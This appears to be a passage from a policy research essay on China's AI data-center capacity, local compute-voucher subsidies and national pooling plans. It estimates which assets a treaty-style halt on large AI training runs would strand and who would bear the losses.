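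Popular Chinese chips deliver less computing than their share of the total suggests. Goldman Sachs estimates that domestic chips do 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026). A server with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips generates between a sixth and a third as much text per day as one with Nvidia's H800. A data hall full of such servers can use all its electricity and still serve far fewer customers than one with imported chips.

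Many older buildings are also unsuited to AI. China's data-center industry developed by renting small amounts of space to many tenants, whereas American developers had spent years building huge sites for a few technology companies. Everlyn and colleagues attribute both the high vacancy and the shortage of AI capacity to this history. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four standard racks in the Chinese statistics, and a hall designed for websites may lack the power and cooling for rows of such servers. The vacancy figures include such halls when they are empty, even though they cannot relieve the shortage of space for AI.

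Remote data centers are too slow for some work, but not all. Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between Shanghai and some of the regions that might serve it, according to 郭. CAICT gives a limit of about 50 milliseconds for text conversation and customer service, 100 for speech with a robot and 200 for generating images or video. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, a remote center could make videos for users in Shanghai but would be too slow for a text chatbot. CAICT also finds that connections between the eight national hubs have largely met the official target of 20 milliseconds, while a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many western facilities had missed it. Both can be right, because a fast link between hubs does not help a center far from either end.

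Time of day causes a further mismatch. Zheng noted that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, and that sellers do not vary the price by the hour to even out demand. A center used to answer users' questions needs enough chips for the busiest part of the day, so some will be mostly idle at night even though the owner needs them at peak hours.

The regional figures reflect several of these causes. The supply shares below are the ministry's for June 2026, from IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The demand shares are market estimates that 郭 cites.

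| Region | Share of AI capacity | Estimated share of demand | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% | −18.1 |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% | −1.4 |
| West | 32.6% | 11% | +21.6 |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% | −2.1 |

If total supply and demand were equal, the west would need outside customers for two-thirds of its capacity, or about 470 of the country's 2,185 EFLOPS. Those 470 EFLOPS aren't necessarily idle, because the estimates presumably assign demand to the customer's location. If a Beijing company rents a full hall in Ulanqab, they would count the demand in the east and the supply in the west.

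National totals are even less helpful for judging whether there is a shortage, because they count every AI chip, wanted or not, while the demand estimate they are compared with covers only high-end computing. 郭 puts that demand at 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 and finds a gap of about 17 percent between it and the capacity in June. Capacity had already grown to 2,450 EFLOPS by the end of July, according to 钛媒体, and 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) reports that it reached 2,592 by the end of September. By these figures the gap closed within three months, but in November an executive at Tencent's financial cloud business still claimed that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. He sells computing, so his claim deserves some caution, but it is hard to reconcile with a general glut.

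### Is China empty?

Everlyn and colleagues call it lazy to assume that China's data centers are empty. Their survey identifies each building's tenants, so it is better evidence than an average from unnamed insiders. GDS and VNET, two Chinese data-center landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026, more than Ulanqab had online the year before. But together they have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba since 2024. Other landlords, many of them unlisted and little known abroad, must have won the rest.

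The SemiAnalysis survey provides the strongest evidence for large buildings with large tenants. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and benefits from showing that the market is bigger and busier than people thought. It also measures buildings in gigawatts, so it may count a hall as leased before the tenant has installed many chips. SemiAnalysis acknowledges high vacancy and fierce price competition. Its findings are consistent with many county data centers being empty, because those centers would add little to a national total of 24 gigawatts.

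Electricity use offers a rough independent check. According to *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026), China's computing facilities consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of 19.4 gigawatts. In the middle of that year, China had 10.85 million standard racks with a rated load of about 27 gigawatts. If cooling and other overheads took a quarter of the electricity, the computers drew about 14.6 gigawatts, or 54 percent of the rated load. Idle servers also draw some power, so the 54 percent figure overstates the work done, and the two statistics may not cover exactly the same facilities. Even so, the result is very difficult to reconcile with four-fifths of all data centers being idle.

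The check is much weaker for AI centers. Electricity use by internet data services rose by more than 40 percent in 2026, according to 钛媒体, but rated AI capacity rose by 177 percent in the year to June. Some of the difference comes from newer chips that do more work per watt and from ordinary servers, which still use much of the electricity. Unused new AI chips could also explain some of it, but these totals cannot show how much.

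In a July 2026 report described by World Journal, Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were moving into new data-center space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. A new hall may therefore be empty because its tenant is still waiting for chips, and occupancy figures don't distinguish it from a hall that has never had a tenant. The owner with a tenant has more to lose from a halt, because if it came before the chips did, a tenant who had planned to train models could cancel or renegotiate, and the owner would lose income that had been close to certain.

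## Compute vouchers and the plan to pool surplus capacity

Local governments with idle chips need customers, and since 2023 many have offered to pay part of the customer's bill. Much of the income that a training halt would threaten is therefore already public money. The central government has also restricted new data-center construction and started a national network to sell the surplus capacity.

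### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher (算力券) is a local government's promise to pay part of a bill for rented computing. Shenzhen, the technology center next to Hong Kong, calls its version a "training voucher" (训力券). Under 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), companies, universities and research institutes in the city can apply if they spend at least 500,000 yuan a year renting AI computing. The applicant signs a contract with an approved provider and submits it for review. The voucher then covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan per applicant per year.

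An approved provider needs a base in Shenzhen, at least 300 PFLOPS of AI capacity (about 300 H100s) and a system that logs use, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025). The customer pays part of the price and covers the rest with the voucher. After finishing the work, the provider redeems the voucher with the city by submitting invoices, usage records and evidence of results, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). The provider and customer cannot have ownership ties, which makes it harder to invent a contract to collect the subsidy.

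If a voucher expires unused, the city pays nothing. A government can therefore announce a large voucher budget and spend little of it.

In Jiangxi, an inland province, customers pay the whole compute bill and then claim back up to 20 percent, to a limit of 1 million yuan a year, under provincial rules in force since August 2026. If claims exceed the year's budget, the province lowers the percentage. On China Telecom's scheduling platform, Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) instead deducts a set percentage from each metered bill until the voucher's value runs out.

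### Budgets from 2024 to 2026

By early 2024 at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, which relays a Financial Times report. The vouchers made computing more affordable but did not increase the supply of chips, which were scarce at the time. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their Nvidia chips for themselves and important clients, and start-ups struggled to rent any.

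The programs grew in 2025. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan and offered to cover up to 80 percent of rental fees, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Chengdu pledged 100 million yuan and Shandong 30 million. Zhuhai, a modest-sized city near Macau, proposed up to 500 million yuan in draft measures that March.

In March 2026 Shanghai was allocating 1 billion yuan a year in compute vouchers, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). That figure comes from an investment-promotion conference and may include vouchers for models and data. Wuhan announced a 100-million-yuan program in June (钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”*). Langfang, a city between Beijing and Tianjin, has proposed 10 million yuan a year with a limit of 1 million per applicant, according to Shanghai Metals Market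 (2026), so ten applicants could use up a year's budget.

All of these figures are budgets or ceilings, and none of the announcements gives the amount customers have claimed. Jiangxi's rules require yearly evaluations, but the rules are too new to have produced useful results. So there is good evidence that vouchers have spread, but very little on whether they fill idle machines.

### What the subsidy changes

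If a firm rents computing for 1 million yuan and a city voucher covers 80 percent, the firm pays 200,000 yuan and the city pays 800,000. The provider receives 1 million yuan, as it would from a customer without a voucher. The voucher shifts most of the cost to the city but does not create any value by itself.

Whether a voucher produces any gain depends on what would have happened without it. If the firm would have rented the chips anyway, the same work is done and the city has simply given the firm 800,000 yuan. If the work is worth only 500,000 yuan to the firm, it would not have paid the full price. If the chips would then have been idle, and electricity and staff cost 150,000 yuan, the voucher produces a gain of 350,000 yuan. But if another customer would have paid the full million for the chips, the voucher has replaced more valuable work with less valuable work. Vouchers therefore make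 most sense at half-empty centers, though customers would rather spend them at busy ones.

When the city also owns the center, 800,000 of the 1 million yuan that the center reports as revenue came from its owner. The center's card-hour utilization rises as much as it would if the customer had paid in full, so the national figures include some demand that governments paid for.

### Which vouchers a halt would affect

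A cap on training would not affect vouchers for using finished models. Many cities now issue these separately as model vouchers or token vouchers (a token is the small piece of text by which AI companies measure use). In 2024, a single Shenzhen voucher covered both training and model use, up to 3 million yuan, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024). The city has since separated the two, and the training voucher now covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the inference needed to check a model during training. The city's industry bureau, 深圳市工业和信息化局, refunds up to 30 percent of purchases for model use, normally up to 1 million yuan.

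Other cities' vouchers separate training from model use less clearly. Shanghai's compute vouchers cover both developing and applying models, although the city has separate vouchers for model use and for buying training data, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Zhuhai's draft allocated 300 million yuan to model vouchers and 500 million to computing vouchers. At least three-eighths of the total would therefore be safe from a cap on training, and probably more, since customers could spend some of the 500 million on inference.

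Most voucher holders train on a small scale. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, the subsidies are enough for small specialized models but not for large general ones. Shanghai's application form describes a made-up firm that rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days and uses them 88 percent of the time. An A800 can perform about 312 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the firm's computation over the 90 days would total about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run.

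The individual jobs on the form are smaller still. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the form's example of a model with 9 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens gives:

6 × 9 billion × 25 billion = 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H100 running at half its rated speed would need about 560,000 hours to reach the ban level of 10²⁴ FLOP. For the largest vouchers, the table shows the contract size at which a firm would use up its yearly voucher limit, and the hourly rent at which that contract would pay for 560,000 hours. The limits for Heilongjiang and Langfang are from Shanghai Metals Market, and those for Beijing are from Beijing Youth Daily's report on the city's first "compute innovation vouchers" in September 2026.

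| Program | Maximum share | Yearly limit per firm (yuan) | Contract that reaches the limit (yuan) | H100 rent at which it buys 10²⁴ FLOP (yuan per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50% | 10 million | 20 million | 36 |
| Heilongjiang | 50% | 4 million | 8 million | 14 |
| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million | 5 million | 9 |
| Beijing (firms in leading incubators) | 25% | 500,000 | 2 million | 3.6 |
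| Langfang (draft) | 50% | 1 million | 2 million | 3.6 |

A rent of 3.6 yuan (about 50 US cents) an hour is implausibly low for an H100, so subsidized firms in Beijing and Langfang would stay well under the ban's cap unless they spent much more of their own money. A firm at Shenzhen's subsidy limit could plausibly exceed the cap, because 36 yuan is about $5. Shanghai went further in July 2026, offering up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent computing for industrial AI models and agents (Yicai Global (2026)). The maximum subsidy alone would buy the necessary hours at 71 yuan each. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, it would buy only a small fraction of the hours needed.

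The draft's reporting rule would affect far more voucher holders than its ban. A single server with eight H100s reaches the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a month, so even small firms could fall under the rule. They could keep training but might wait weeks for approval.

### Beijing's curbs on new centers

Vouchers bring customers to existing centers but don't stop local governments from building more. State investment in data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to the Reuters review of procurement documents. Early in 2025 the NDRC, the state planner, began a nationwide assessment of the industry. The NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. A source told Reuters that new projects would have to meet a minimum utilization rate and have a signed agreement to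 buy their computing power, but did not give the thresholds.

Requiring a buyer addresses the habit of building first and looking for tenants later. However, a local government can satisfy the requirement by asking another state company to sign. A project manager told Reuters that investors already expected governments and state firms to be the buyers. The rise in large data-center contracts in 2026 shows the curbs did not stop the boom, although they may have moved it toward bigger projects.

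Better screening would also raise the cost of a halt, because more of the new centers would have a signed customer to lose.

### A national network to resell the surplus

The other part of the plan is a state-run cloud service that would sell computing from many owners. MIIT is working on it with the three state carriers. Chen Yili, an engineer at MIIT's think tank CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that the aim was to connect public computing nationwide to a common standard by 2028. Customers would state how much computing and network capacity they needed, without worrying about which chips supplied it.

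The official design has one national node and others for regions and industries. An owner registers its machines with a node, which gives them a standard identification code and reports them to the national node. When a customer submits a request, software recommends a site and a route for the data, and the node handles the sale and schedules the job.

The national platform that monitors 1,129 facilities could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Global Times. China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI capacity at the time, so the platform could direct at most about 7 percent of it. Three months later, Shanghai claimed 140,000 PFLOPS for its own platform, more than the national platform's figure. Either the two platforms use different definitions or much of the city's pool was not open to the national platform. Shanghai was still recruiting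 suppliers in June 2026.

Smaller marketplaces have opened in the meantime. MIIT is promoting "compute supermarkets", where customers compare and buy computing online, and "compute banks", where owners deposit idle capacity for others to use. Supermarkets operate in Inner Mongolia, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and the first bank began a trial in Xiong'an, south of Beijing, in May 2026, according to AFPBB News. That month the national platform also opened a section where small firms pay by the card-hour or the token, according to People's Daily Online.

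Computing time cannot be stored, so the comparison to a bank is misleading. The "bank" can at best find another user for an hour when a chip would otherwise be idle, and give the owner credit toward a later hour. Even this requires a common unit. Ying Zhiwei, a vice president of the Chinese chip designer Hygon, told UDN that idle capacity would hardly circulate if each company's hardware was like a currency that could not be exchanged for the others.

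### Why pooling helps inference more than training

Mixing chip brands hinders training more than inference, because each customer's training program has to be reworked for an unfamiliar brand and a mixed group tends to run at the speed of its slowest chips. For inference, the owner can adapt a popular model to its own chips once and sell the answers by the token, and customers don't need to know which chips produced them. Chen's plan to hide the hardware from customers is therefore much more realistic for inference.

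Distance also matters more when several sites share one training run, because the delay recurs at every exchange between chips. Faster links have made some sharing affordable. The yearly cost of a connection has fallen from over 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000, according to China Securities Journal, and Fang Lei of 九章云极 said that model developers could now combine computing from two suppliers in different places. He did not say how large a training run such a link could support. But Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told the newspaper that matching jobs to machines was very complex, since each stage of a job may need different chips and storage, and the data may be far away.

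Local governments have good reason to spend their money at home, but their vouchers also work against the national network, which depends on customers buying compute elsewhere. Shenzhen pays only providers with a base in the city, and Jiangxi requires suppliers to be able to serve customers locally. A Shenzhen firm that finds a cheaper idle cluster in Gansu could lose half its subsidy-backed budget by using it, unless the cluster's owner also qualified in Shenzhen.

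If the network works, it would soften the effect of a halt on owners by helping them find inference customers for chips that had been training models. It would also spread any fall in rents more widely, because those chips would compete with chips in every other center in the pool.

### Cheaper electricity and the cost of a halt

Local governments have also increased electricity subsidies that cut the bills of some of China's largest data centers by up to half, according to a November 2025 Financial Times report cited in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Technology companies had complained that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, cost more to run because most are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

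Like cheap western power, the subsidy saves little relative to the total cost of a new center, but it matters much more once the chips are paid for. Electricity can be 70 percent of operating costs, so half-price power could cut the cost of keeping a center open by about a third. After a halt, such a subsidy could keep chips running on low-priced inference work that would not otherwise cover the cost of running them.

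In the voucher example, suppose a halt forbids the 1-million-yuan job at a city-owned center. The center loses 1 million yuan in revenue but saves 150,000 in running costs, and the city saves its 800,000-yuan subsidy, so together they lose 50,000 yuan. If the customer had been paying the full price, they would have lost 850,000. A halt would therefore cost local governments far more when it stops full-price jobs than when it stops jobs subsidized by vouchers.

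Those losses would add to the construction debts, power subsidies and model vouchers that governments would still be paying. Owners would probably ask for larger subsidies to attract inference customers, and Hubei has already extended its compute vouchers to model and token services. Shanghai could afford to offer more. Inland and second-tier cities may have to cut their voucher programs even without a halt, the Foreign Policy Research Institute warns, because the programs need continuous funding and may bring no quick return.

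## Which assets a halt would strand, and which would stay in use

An owner who lost training customers to a halt would try to sell capacity on the same machines for inference. That would be fairly easy for a company with good chips and a popular app, but much harder for a county center with an unpopular brand of chip, particularly once better-equipped owners were competing for the same customers.

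### How much of the computing is training

Training makes up 25 percent of China's AI computing, according to 郭, whose commentary doesn't give a source or explain whether the share refers to chips installed or work done. Other Chinese estimates are close. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI算力從模型訓練轉到推理 陸科技大廠競逐AI辦公賽道*, CAICT expected inference to account for 70.5 percent of the AI computing load in 2026, which leaves 29.5 percent for training. The National Data Administration estimated in April that inference demand would eventually be at least three times training demand, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国2025年のAIトレーニング・推論用データ量、42.86％増加* (2026). A ratio of three to one would put training at 25 percent, so 郭's figure may be a forecast presented as a current share.

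Forecasters expect training's share to keep falling. China Telecom's research institute forecasts 20 percent in 2029, according to 王 and 孙's *我国词元需求呈现爆发式增长 预计2026年消耗量将达到10亿亿* (2026). An official at CCID, a research center under MIIT, expects 15 percent, apparently by 2030, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

Worldwide estimates of training's share are higher. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (刘劲, 杨燕 and 李嘉欣, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey put inference at 47 percent of AI computing in 2025, which leaves 53 percent for training. The research firm Gartner's 2026 forecast for AI computing rented from cloud companies implies a training share of 45 percent. A lower share in China is plausible, because the largest training runs need advanced chips that are scarce there, while Chinese apps have hundreds of millions of users.

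Individual model developers can depend far more on training. The research group Epoch AI used stock-market filings to break down the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development and $38 million on inference. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development and $9 million on inference. Research and development took 79 percent of MiniMax's computing budget and 95 percent of Z.ai's. Both were young companies with little revenue, so their budgets are a poor guide to ByteDance's or Alibaba's.

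Final training of released models uses a minority of that research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that this training took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research computing budget and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. The rest went to experiments, to generating artificial training data and to models the companies never released. Many experiments would fall below a halt's limit, but a company has little reason to pay for experiments toward a model it is not allowed to train. A halt could therefore end much more computing than it formally banned. Both companies mostly rent their computing, so many of the chips left idle would belong to someone else.

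For the whole country, a training share of 25 to 29.5 percent would be 650 to 765 of the 2,592 EFLOPS installed at the end of September 2026. If the share refers to work done, fewer chips are used for training, because many sit idle. At the 36.8 percent card-hour utilization that CAICT found for 2025, a quarter of the work would occupy about 9 percent of capacity, or 240 EFLOPS. That is probably too low, since the utilization figure seems to exclude the busiest clusters. Training below the limit would also continue, so a halt would release somewhat less capacity than either estimate.

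### What a training cluster needs to serve users

Inference can run on separate groups of chips instead of thousands working as one. An operator loads a copy of the finished model onto each group, and each group serves different users. Chips that share a copy need fast links, but ordinary networking is enough between groups. A good training cluster can therefore run inference, although its owner gets little benefit from the expensive network that connects the groups.

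Memory often matters more than rated speed. To generate each token, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from its memory, though some models use only part of their parameters at a time. 刘劲 and colleagues give the example of an H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes about 21 milliseconds per token to read the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Operators use each reading to generate a token for dozens of users, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. A center's capacity in EFLOPS is therefore a poor guide to how many answers it can sell.

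Memory size also limits which models a chip can run. At one byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 gigabytes. It fits on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, but not on Chinese designer Moore Threads' MTT S4000, which has 48. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The S4000 could then hold it, with enough memory left to serve a few users at once.

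A converted cluster may also need more ordinary processors (CPUs). Intel says data centers typically have one CPU for every eight AI chips in training and one for every four in inference. The ratio may approach one to one for agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, because they also run code and search databases. An owner with 10,000 AI chips and 1,250 CPUs would need 2,500 CPUs for ordinary inference and might want 10,000 for agents. Intel sells CPUs, so its highest figure deserves some caution.

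Nvidia's software is easier to replace for inference than for training, which relies heavily on tools the company has developed over nearly two decades. Free inference programs such as vLLM already have versions for Huawei's Ascend chips. Customers can also test an unfamiliar chip by sending it a small share of their requests, whereas a failed training run may waste months. Adapting a model to a different chip still takes skilled engineers. Epoch AI (2026) found a ByteDance job posting that gives priority to people who can optimize inference and training on Huawei and Cambricon chips.

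Finally, a local center would need customers. Three companies handled 87.5 percent of the model use bought through Chinese public clouds in 2025, according to IDC figures in 聯合新聞網's *AI推理需求增 陸企搶建Token工廠* (2026): ByteDance's Volcano Engine with 49.5 percent, Alibaba with 28 percent and Baidu with 10 percent. All three have large clusters of their own. A local center would have to rent chips to them or find users they serve poorly, such as hospitals and government offices that want to keep their data nearby.

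### Which work can tolerate the distance

The delay between Shanghai and some other regions can reach 100 milliseconds, twenty times the 5 milliseconds that 郭 uses as the standard for computing close to a city. MIIT's 2026 target for computing within a metropolitan area is stricter, at 1 millisecond, according to 心智观察所. Self-driving cars that depend on outside computers need responses within a few milliseconds, so a distant center cannot serve them, but few other kinds of inference need responses that fast.

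A chatbot that takes 21 milliseconds per token needs 6.3 seconds to write a 300-token answer, and a network delay of 100 milliseconds would raise that to 6.4 seconds. Many users would hardly notice the difference, although CAICT's limit of about 50 milliseconds for text conversation would rule out a site with that delay. Delay matters more in speech, because people notice even short pauses in conversation.

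If an agent calls a distant model 30 times in succession, the network delays add three seconds, which matters little in a job that takes several minutes. Batch work, such as summarizing a company's archive overnight, can tolerate far longer delays. But some of the batch work now done in western China, including the production of artificial training data, would end if training stopped.

Distance alone would strand few chips in western China. But customers would still choose a nearer data center for the same service at the same price, so owners of remote centers would have to charge less or specialize in work that can wait.

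### The assets one class at a time

The table shows the expected effects of the three halt designs on six kinds of asset. It assumes a training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that still allows inference, a cluster cap low enough to affect most AI centers, and consolidation on the terms of the MIRI draft. The entries are inferred from those terms and the condition of the assets, since no study has measured the effects.

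| Asset | Training ban only | Cap on cluster size | Monitored consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' training clusters | Most chips move to inference; part of the network is wasted | Heavy loss, as owners must split clusters | Stay in place under inspection |
| State carriers' clusters | Most chips move to inference | Owners must split large clusters but have other sites | Large sites stay; small ones may merge |
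| Local centers with weak chips | Little direct loss; rents fall | Owners must split clusters that few customers use | Chips may leave, and the hall stands empty |
| Remote western sites | Lose their intended work; keep batch jobs and some agents | Large campuses lose their main advantage | Large campuses may receive chips; small sites may lose them |
| Buildings and power without chips | Lose possible training tenants | May gain tenants who need to spread out | Gain if chosen as a site; otherwise lose future tenants |
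| Projects signed but not built | Developers cancel some and redesign others for inference | Developers redesign or divide them | Wait for an approved site and tracked chips |

The technology companies would adapt most easily to a training ban, because they have the best chips and run popular apps, but they would suffer most from a cluster cap. Scher and colleagues count chips in the same building as one cluster even if no cable connects them. If a cap used that definition, owners would have to move chips to other buildings, not just disconnect them.

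A low cap would also damage inference, particularly in China. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one machine, the CloudMatrix 384, which can spread a very large model across all of them. Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow reported more than 1,920 tokens a second per chip when running DeepSeek-R1, which is comparable to an H100's rate. The MIRI draft lists the CloudMatrix as an example of a cluster that a state must declare. Having to declare it would do little harm, but a cap at the same threshold would forbid the machine. Nvidia's 72-chip servers would also exceed the threshold, while a server with eight H100s would not.

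The carriers have shown that a large cluster of Chinese chips in the country's remote west can run inference. China Mobile says its cluster of 10,000 domestic chips in Qingyang, Gansu, was at first only 67 percent utilized, and that better software and communication between chips raised this to over 90 percent. The company doesn't define utilization in the account that 刘劲 and colleagues relay, and few local owners have China Mobile's engineers or customers.

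Many local centers were never good at training. According to 心智观察所, a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less useful work than a well-tuned one of 200. Slow connections between servers matter less for inference, so a training ban would forbid the work these centers did worst. Consolidation would hurt them more than the ban. Owners might lose their chips to another site. They also could not freely scrap old chips, because the draft treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it forbids selling their parts without permission.

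Consolidation could favor the largest western campuses, because a few of them would be much easier to inspect than hundreds of county centers. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours, and Ulanqab is close enough to Beijing to meet that limit. The green-technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

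Owners of buildings without chips might even benefit from a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that some declared facilities would need more space for the chips moving in, and an empty hall with a working power connection could provide it quickly. Halls designed to host websites would first need better power and cooling. Whether a particular owner benefited would depend on which sites the government chose.

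Everlyn and colleagues count 30 gigawatts of planned projects without delivery dates and 20 gigawatts with them. The undated projects are mostly intentions, so canceling them would strand little investment. Developers of the dated projects could often change the design to suit inference. Under the MIRI draft, however, new chips could go only to declared facilities, and any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production, so some finished data halls might wait longer for chips.

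### Could inference absorb the released chips?

If training takes a quarter of the computing in use and all of it stopped, the released chips would increase the supply for inference by a third. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 文, and to over 175 trillion by June, according to IT之家. The increase of about 25 percent from March to June suggests that, at the same pace, demand could grow by a third in about four months, enough to use the released chips.

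But owners are also installing new chips. Growth of 25 percent a quarter compounds to 144 percent a year, almost the same as the 146 percent growth in AI capacity in the year to September. On these figures, new chips alone would meet the extra demand, and chips freed from training would be needed only if construction slowed or existing shortages were severe.

Token use may be growing faster than this. Both counts are minimums and come from different bodies. A government spokesman said in July that daily use had reached "several hundred trillion" tokens, according to Global Times. China Telecom's research institute expects 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, an average of 274 trillion a day. Its longer forecast is less reliable because it predicts 35 quintillion tokens in 2030 and growth of nearly twelvefold a year, but its 2026 and 2030 totals imply only a little over fourfold.

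Tokens also differ in how much computing they need, and hardware is getting better at producing them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, so demand has to grow faster than the number of chips to keep them equally busy.

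People give better models harder jobs, which use more tokens, so a halt would remove one source of growth in demand, but others would remain. Users now submit much longer documents than they did two years ago, and an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation, according to figures from Anthropic that 刘劲 and colleagues cite. Firms that don't yet use existing models could also adopt them. If builders cut back, demand would probably absorb the popular chips within a year or so, but it would take much longer to absorb chips that customers already avoid.

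### Falling rents and slower aging

A technology company with chips no longer needed for training would probably use them first for its own apps. It could then stop renting chips from other owners, and finally rent out any it had left over. The last two steps would tend to lower rental prices.

Even a modest surplus of chips may substantially expand China's rental market. Rented computing makes up only 5 percent of the country's total supply, according to a Tencent cloud executive quoted by Yicai Global. If training uses a quarter of the supply and owners rent out a tenth of those chips after a halt, they would add 2.5 percent of the total supply to the rental market, expanding it by half. The 5 percent figure is uncertain because the executive doesn't define rental, and cloud companies sell much of their computing in other ways.

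A halt could lead a local data center to lose a customer even if it bans nothing that either of them does. In a made-up example, a hospital rents a chip at the center for 3 yuan an hour. An Nvidia chip that does twice the work rents for 8 yuan an hour, or 4 yuan for the same work, so the hospital stays with the center. After a halt, the Nvidia chip's rent falls to 5 yuan, or 2.5 yuan for the same work. The center then has to cut its price by at least a sixth or lose the hospital. If the lower price does not cover electricity and staff, the center will switch the chip off.

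A halt could also let chips already in use run the best permitted models for longer. AI chips lose value partly because new models need more memory and faster links, and partly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If developers could not train larger models, the first cause would largely disappear. Owners of unpopular chips might benefit too, because their engineers could adapt a fixed set of models to those chips once and use the result for years.

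Epoch AI's figures on agent capacity suggest that the second cause would remain. The MIRI draft would let monitored factories keep making chips, and sales between member countries would normally be approved. But the United States and China would both have to agree to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. China might therefore remain short of new advanced chips, and that shortage would help existing chips keep their value.

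The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that without a halt, a chip earns 10 units of rent in its first year and its rent then falls by 30 percent a year. With a halt, it earns 8 units in its first year, but its rent falls by only 15 percent a year because it ages more slowly.

| Year | Rent without a halt | Rent with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
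| Total | 25.3 | 25.5 |

The owner loses money for two years and makes it back in the next two. This result is slightly worse for the owner than it appears, because an owner with loans to repay might not last that long and money received later is worth less. If rent initially fell by 40 percent, slower aging would not make up for it within four years.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on how fast inference demand grows compared with the supply of released and newly made chips. It also depends on how long buyers expect the halt to last. If they thought it would end in a year, they would pay little extra for the possibility that a chip might stay useful for five. Strong demand makes a net gain possible for scarce high-end chips, but the fall in rents is likely to outweigh any gain for weak chips in local centers, because their owners have few customers and little room to cut prices.

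### Would a halt strand the idle local centers?

The idle local centers had mostly lost their value before any halt. According to 心智观察所, local governments planned many of them in 2023 and 2024, expecting a rush to train large models. Most companies then found they only needed to use or adjust an existing model. Official policy has also moved toward concentrating training in large clusters and spreading inference closer to users. 心智观察所 expects some local centers to become inference sites or join larger networks, and others to remain underused until their owners write them off.

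A halt could still reduce the value of a center whose owners hoped for training customers. The center in Jiashan, with 15 EFLOPS designed for training new models, has much more value to lose than a five-year-old hall of chips few customers want. Its location near Shanghai would make it easier to convert to inference, though its owners might still earn less than they had expected from training.

The value of an idle center's chance to win training customers depends on how likely it was to find them. If a center had a one-in-ten chance of finding a customer worth 10 million yuan a year, the halt would cost it an expected 1 million yuan a year. Counting the full 10 million would overstate the loss, because the center would probably never have found that customer.

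## How large the loss could be, and who would carry it

A halt would cut an owner's income in every year the asset had left, so one year's lost rent understates the damage. A formula that covers all those years is:

stranded value = present value of net income without a halt − present value of net income with a halt

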